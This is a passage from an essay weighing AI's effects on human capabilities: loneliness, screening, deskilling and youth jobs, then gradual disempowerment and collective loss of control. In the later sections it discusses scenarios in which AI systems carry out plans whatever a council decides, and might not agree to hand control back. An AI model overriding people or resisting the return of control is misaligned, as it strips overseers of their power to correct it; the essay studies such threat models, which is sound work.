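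*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compares 306 people who gave up AI for fourteen days with 319 who gave it up for one. Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028), whose members also had more social interaction. In daily measurements, the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks. This is better evidence of harm than the correlation in Fang's trial, because the study assigned people to the groups at random. But participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has agreed to a two-week break may make an effort to see friends. The improvement also may not outlast the experiment.

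Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the comparison slightly favoured the human because the pairs had met face to face beforehand. The benefit may depend less on the technology than on what it replaces, since a companion is likely to help someone who would otherwise watch television but may not help someone who would otherwise see a friend.

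All of this evidence concerns functionings and feelings, measured over weeks. No trial tested whether people had become worse at making friends, and none showed that they had fewer people to befriend. The second possibility is harder to study by randomizing individuals, because the opportunity for company depends on other people, which is also what made the valley's town meetings vulnerable. If half the people in a town spend their evenings with AI companions, the other half have fewer neighbours to call on. A trial that compares two groups of individuals would miss this loss, because it falls on both groups alike. To detect it, researchers would have to assign AI companions to whole towns or schools and compare those.

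The people most at risk of falling below a threshold of affiliation are probably those with nobody else. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' sample treated the AI as a partner and said they could not find anyone in real life. They had little affiliation by Nussbaum's standard, but they may have had as little before they used the chatbot. Anyone who claims that the chatbot reduced it would need to show that these users would otherwise have found company.

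### Health

AI's clearest measured gains for the capability of bodily health come from screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI that sorted scans by risk. In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 per cent less reading work. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, and screening always finds some that would never have caused harm. In results published in 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, which is reassuring, but the difference could have been chance.

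The women in the AI group lost no ability and gained a better chance of early treatment, so the result shows a wider opportunity. The result also matters for a threshold in places with too few radiologists to screen everyone, because halving their work could extend screening to women who now get none. Sweden does not have that shortage. Conversion factors also matter, because a scan helps only a woman who can reach a clinic and afford the treatment.

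Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The doctors may have lost an internal capability, and unlike the participants in the fraction experiments, they were experienced specialists. However, the study was observational, and the later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

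A doctor's loss of practice doesn't harm a patient while the AI works and the doctor uses it. She is worse off if she needs a colonoscopy on a day when the AI fails, or in a hospital that doesn't have it. Her own abilities haven't changed, but her health is less secure because it depends on a skill that somebody else has stopped practising. Wolff and de-Shalit's idea of capability security describes this loss better than a threshold does, because she may stay above the threshold all her life and still have been at greater risk of falling below it.

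### Work and income

The tenth capability on Nussbaum's list includes being able to seek work on equal terms with others. The most discussed evidence that AI has affected this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked the employment of millions of workers using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After late 2022, employment fell among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no large-scale job losses among workers in general.

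Other causes are possible. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. A change in tax law also made it more expensive for American companies to employ software developers. All three would reduce hiring in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, and hiring freezes affect beginners first.

In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm at the same time, so that a shock to the whole firm would affect both groups. The employment gap remained, as it did when they left out technology companies. They also found that young workers' employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. These results suggest that a general slump in technology is not the whole explanation. But firms did not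 adopt AI at random, so they may have cut beginners' jobs in exposed occupations for other reasons.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that widespread chatbot use had almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Both this and the American result can be true, since Danish workers who already had jobs may have kept them while American firms hired fewer beginners. Denmark's labour market also works differently, and two years is a short time for effects to appear.

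If AI does explain the American gap, young people are as talented as before but have less opportunity, because fewer employers will hire them in these occupations. This could later weaken their internal capabilities too, since people become good programmers or accountants largely by being paid to do the work before they are good at it.

It is less clear that anyone has fallen below a threshold. Nobody is owed a job in software, and a gap of 19 per cent between groups does not mean that 19 per cent of young people are out of work. Some will have gone into nursing or building, stayed at university, or found another job that is no worse. Payroll records for one occupation cannot distinguish them from those who found nothing. To judge whether young people have the capability, a researcher would need to follow individuals and ask what work was open to them, at what pay, and whether they had any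 say in it. The phrase "on equal terms" allows a narrower claim, because people born a few years earlier got into the same occupations more easily with the same qualifications. That is a loss relative to an earlier date, and it would count even if every young person had enough to live on.

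## Loss of collective control to AI systems

Trials and payroll records contain data on individuals, so they are little evidence of whether a population still controls its institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could end that control.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve human interests because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep wage earners healthy and educated, and it depends on clerks and soldiers, who might refuse its orders. A culture that ruined the people who carried it would struggle to last.

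Firms and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, and this reason disappears if AI systems do the work better. Firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't, and governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Voting and consumer choice then weaken as well, because companies spend some of their new wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. The state may not protect citizens' place in the economy, because it is under the same pressure. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. They distinguish *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need, from *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence compared with AI systems. Absolute disempowerment would count as decline on any list of goods,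 but relative disempowerment is harder to judge.

Oil-funded governments offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that do not depend on their citizens' labour, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable. Their rulers provide free schooling and health care but allow citizens little say in government. The two countries are therefore a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for destitution, although their rulers are still people and still need soldiers, officials and foreign workers.

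*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the thesis by arguing that governments attend to visible emergencies and neglect slow losses. It describes a scenario in which elections continue for decades while representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Sharma and colleagues connect the thesis to their study of chatbot conversations. They suggest that if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values, but do it more cheaply than people alone, competition could spread those departures through the economy and culture. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go further, arguing in a passage that Marcus quotes approvingly in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that current AI systems wear down civic institutions whether or not anyone intends it. All three are arguments about what may happen, and none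 measures a population's loss of control.

### Would everyone lose control?

According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a few people gaining control while the rest lose it is likelier than everyone losing control. Even if wages disappear, people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing power, provided that developers had made AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The notes put the chance of everyone losing control under those conditions at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That ratio is a guess, but the reasoning about incentives is plausible. It changes who would be to blame more than it changes most people's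 prospects, since they would lose their say in either case.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people act on their interpretation of events, as customers do when they withdraw money from a bank they believe is failing, and that they will organise against a loss of control. He expects conflict, reversals and countries that take different paths. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. People must also notice a loss before they can resist it, and in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that losing control might feel like convenience or relief. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that control would be lost smoothly and without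 opposition, but he doesn't show that opposition would succeed.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring control through *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Suppose the valley's water board has five members and decides by majority. Any three members then form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows who can outvote the others as AI systems take seats.

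| Members of the board | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| three people and two AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| two people and three AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, the people can still get their way if they all agree. With three, they cannot pass anything without an AI member's vote, and the AI members no longer need the people's votes. People can also lose control if they are removed from decisions altogether, or if an AI system chooses which options the board sees, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Under agenda control, all five board members could still be people and the first row of the table would not change, so an observer would also have to ask who wrote the options.

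*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which models AI in terms of capabilities, classes this kind of control as a form of domination. One agent shapes another's information or circumstances so that the second agent chooses what the first wants, whatever the second agent's own values are. The objection is that the influence is illegitimate, so it applies even if the board ends up with an excellent plan for the river.

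Moon and Boudreaux identify a final stage at which one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could as easily be a few people as AI systems, so the measure is useful for either outcome. It works best where there are votes and offices to count. It is harder to list the coalitions that decide what a market produces or which songs become popular.

### A comfortable valley without control

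Suppose that AI systems run a valley's schools, clinics, water and budget. Everyone there is healthy, well educated, comfortably off and free to say what they like, and surveys find them content. They elect a council every four years. The council debates the plans that the systems draft, but the systems carry out the plans whether or not the council approves.

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), that of a good despot of superhuman energy "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill thought such a ruler could hardly exist, but he assumed one could because he believed the arrangement would be bad even if it worked.

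Nussbaum's list yields the clearest judgment of the valley. Nobody there can take an effective part in the political choices that govern their lives, so every resident lacks the political half of the tenth capability, and good health cannot make up for it. A defender might reply that the systems study what residents want and provide it. If the systems would give way when residents insisted on something the systems considered unwise, residents would have an effective say that they rarely needed to use. In this valley the systems would not give way. However, Nussbaum overstates how bad such a life is when she writes, in a 1997 passage quoted by Ratti and Graves, that a society which overrides these liberties delivers "a merely animal level of satisfaction", since the residents study, fall in love, worship and argue about books.

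Rawls's list gives a less direct answer. Residents keep the vote and freedom of speech, so their political liberties formally survive. But Rawls separates a liberty from its *worth*, which depends on what a person can achieve by using it, and he requires the political liberties to have *fair value*, meaning that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy, whatever their social class. This requirement was meant to stop the rich from outweighing the poor. Taken literally, it is met in the comfortable valley, where nobody can influence policy and everyone's chances are therefore equal. The loss appears under another item on his list, the powers of offices, since a council seat now carries none. A Rawlsian can add that citizens need the political liberties to exercise their sense of justice on real questions, which they can hardly do if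 they have no questions to decide.

Objective lists of wellbeing may not count the residents' loss of control as a decline, because none of the five lists compared earlier includes political influence. The residents have friends, knowledge and health, and they can achieve difficult things in music or mountaineering. Parfit's suggested list of bad things includes deception and the loss of liberty or dignity, so it would count as a loss if the systems hid options from the council. If the systems are open about what they do, a critic has to argue that the residents' position is itself undignified.

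*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) attempts this by arguing that people who lose autonomy become something lesser, more like slaves. It recalls James Henry Hammond, an American politician who defended slavery by claiming that Southern slaves were happy. His example is a reminder that rulers who describe their subjects as happy may be serving themselves. But the autonomy in the paper's argument includes deciding what to believe and whom to love, and the valley's residents still decide these things. They resemble slaves only in living under a power they cannot check.

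### Delegation and withering

The residents may have chosen all this. People don't lose control of a task just by handing it to someone else. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice, for example, can still refuse the operation. The Alignment Forum notes argue that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions over might increase people's effective control.

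This is a serious argument, because control involves getting results as well as making choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. If the earlier residents voted for clean water and never got it, they had less control over the river than their votes suggest. But residents who receive clean water and cannot ask for anything else have lost the ability to set goals. Chin and colleagues also point out that control exists at different levels. The valley's residents could let AI systems open and close the sluices every hour and still decide for themselves whether to dam the river.

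Delegation leaves the capability intact as long as people can take the decision back. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might become unable to. The AI systems might not agree to return control. Even if they did, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly and complicated.

The second can happen just because time passes. Suppose that 200 residents know how to run the water board when the valley hands it over, that their ages are spread evenly between thirty and seventy, and that nobody new learns. After twenty years half of them are over seventy, and after forty all of them are. Mill thought the form of government also shapes character. In the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he argued that popular government favours active people over passive ones. He based this on argument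 and historical comparison, not measurement, and the trials of AI use are too short to confirm it for a whole population.

The forty years also matter morally. The people who handed over the board knew what they were giving up and could have reversed their decision, but their grandchildren inherited an arrangement they had never chosen and could not undo. The fact that the original choice was free therefore answers a complaint on the grandparents' behalf, but not on the grandchildren's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The valley could run its water board by hand for one month a year, as a hospital tests its generators, and treat a failure as evidence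 that it has come to depend on the AI.

### Goods held at another's discretion

Wolff and de-Shalit's idea of capability security, which they also express as a *genuine opportunity for secure functioning*, lets a critic object to a loss of collective control even with a list that omits political influence. Suppose a town's residents are healthy today but cannot make anyone keep their clinics open. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the institutions that run the clinics no longer need the residents to be healthy, so the residents' health is not secure.

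Small yearly risks add up over a lifetime. If the chance that AI systems withdraw medical care is 1 per cent in any year, the chance that they do so at least once in fifty years is about 40 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the fifty-year risk is about 5 per cent. Nobody knows which yearly figure is closer to the truth, and the true one may be lower than both. A town that governs itself can also vote to close its clinic, so a critic would have to show that the risk is higher under AI control.

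The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination does not depend on such estimates. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his definition, under which someone dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices "with impunity and at will". A kind master who will never use his power therefore still dominates. People avoid domination through what Pettit calls antipower, the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern them, and the residents lack it. Whether an AI system counts as "someone" is debatable, but a company or official that can instruct the system certainly does.

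*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues against relying on this idea, because nobody could remove every possibility of domination and trying to would be undesirable. A surgeon has power over an unconscious patient, for example, and few patients would want to change that. This suggests that the security argument is better for judging decline, because it identifies something residents stand to lose and lets an observer compare the risk at two dates.

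### Control by a people and control by each person

Nussbaum treats capabilities as belonging to individuals, but hardly any individual ever controlled the valley. If there are 1,001 voters and everyone else's vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss, one resident's vote decides the outcome about once in 40 times. In a country with 100 million voters, it would do so about once in 12,500. Most real votes are less evenly balanced, so the usual chance is smaller. By this measure, ending elections takes very little from each person, even though the voters as a group lose all their power to decide the outcome.

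In 2002 the sociologist Peter Evans argued that poor people usually gain the freedoms they value by organising in unions, parties and village councils, so the capability approach should recognise *collective capabilities*. Sen replied that in most such cases the freedom still belongs to individuals, even if they depend on others to obtain it. He allowed that some capabilities are collective, such as humanity's ability to cut child mortality drastically. A say over institutions seems to fit both descriptions, because each resident takes part as an individual, but her participation is effective only if her group can decide something. An observer must therefore establish what the group controls before assessing any individual. This does not require claiming that a group has interests apart from its members'.

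*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* treats *collective self-determination* as a value distinct from individual liberty and from people's standing as equals. The comfortable valley illustrates the difference. Nobody interferes with the residents' private lives or outranks anyone else, but the residents no longer collectively shape the rules they live under.

Claims about humanity as a whole are harder to support. Humanity has no central authority that sets goals, as Chin and colleagues note, so it may never have had control to lose. Particular peoples have had some control, but to judge whether they have lost it, we need to measure how much they had. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Critics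 have replied that ordinary and rich Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary citizens still get much of what they want. If they get it because the rich want it too, their position was already fairly close to that of people in the comfortable valley.

### Do people agree on what has been lost?

The evidence mostly suggests that agreement is weakest on the goods this claim of decline depends on. Political influence had weaker support than health or education in the surveys and consultations, and some believers put obedience above choice. Kulveit and colleagues grant in a footnote that how much people value individual freedom depends on their culture.

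However, researchers asked people how much they valued having a say themselves, not how they would feel if no human had one. A monarchist, an admirer of expert government and a devout resident who follows her elders disagree about who should rule, but all three expect the rulers to be human. In the comfortable valley, the king, the experts and the elders have no more influence than anyone else. People might therefore agree much more widely that *some* people should be able to correct their institutions than that *everyone* should have an equal say. This is a guess, though a survey could test it. Even if it is right, the agreement would not extend to rejecting the outcome described as likelier in the Alignment Forum notes, because a society in which fifty people control the AI systems would satisfy the monarchist.

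The best reply in that case starts from goods that people already agree on. Someone who cares nothing for politics but wants her grandchildren to have a doctor has a reason to want them to be able to act if the clinic closes, even if she doesn't value self-government for its own sake. She and the critic can then argue about how reliably institutions that don't need people will go on serving them, which is a question of fact. If the AI systems are certain to remain benevolent, the reply loses its force, and the critic has to appeal to equal citizenship or collective self-determination, which a contented resident may not accept as reasons.

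Without that certainty, residents who reject the critic's values could still agree to keep the means of taking control back. This would have drawbacks, such as training people who may never use their skills and, for a month each year, letting the water board make worse decisions than the machines would.
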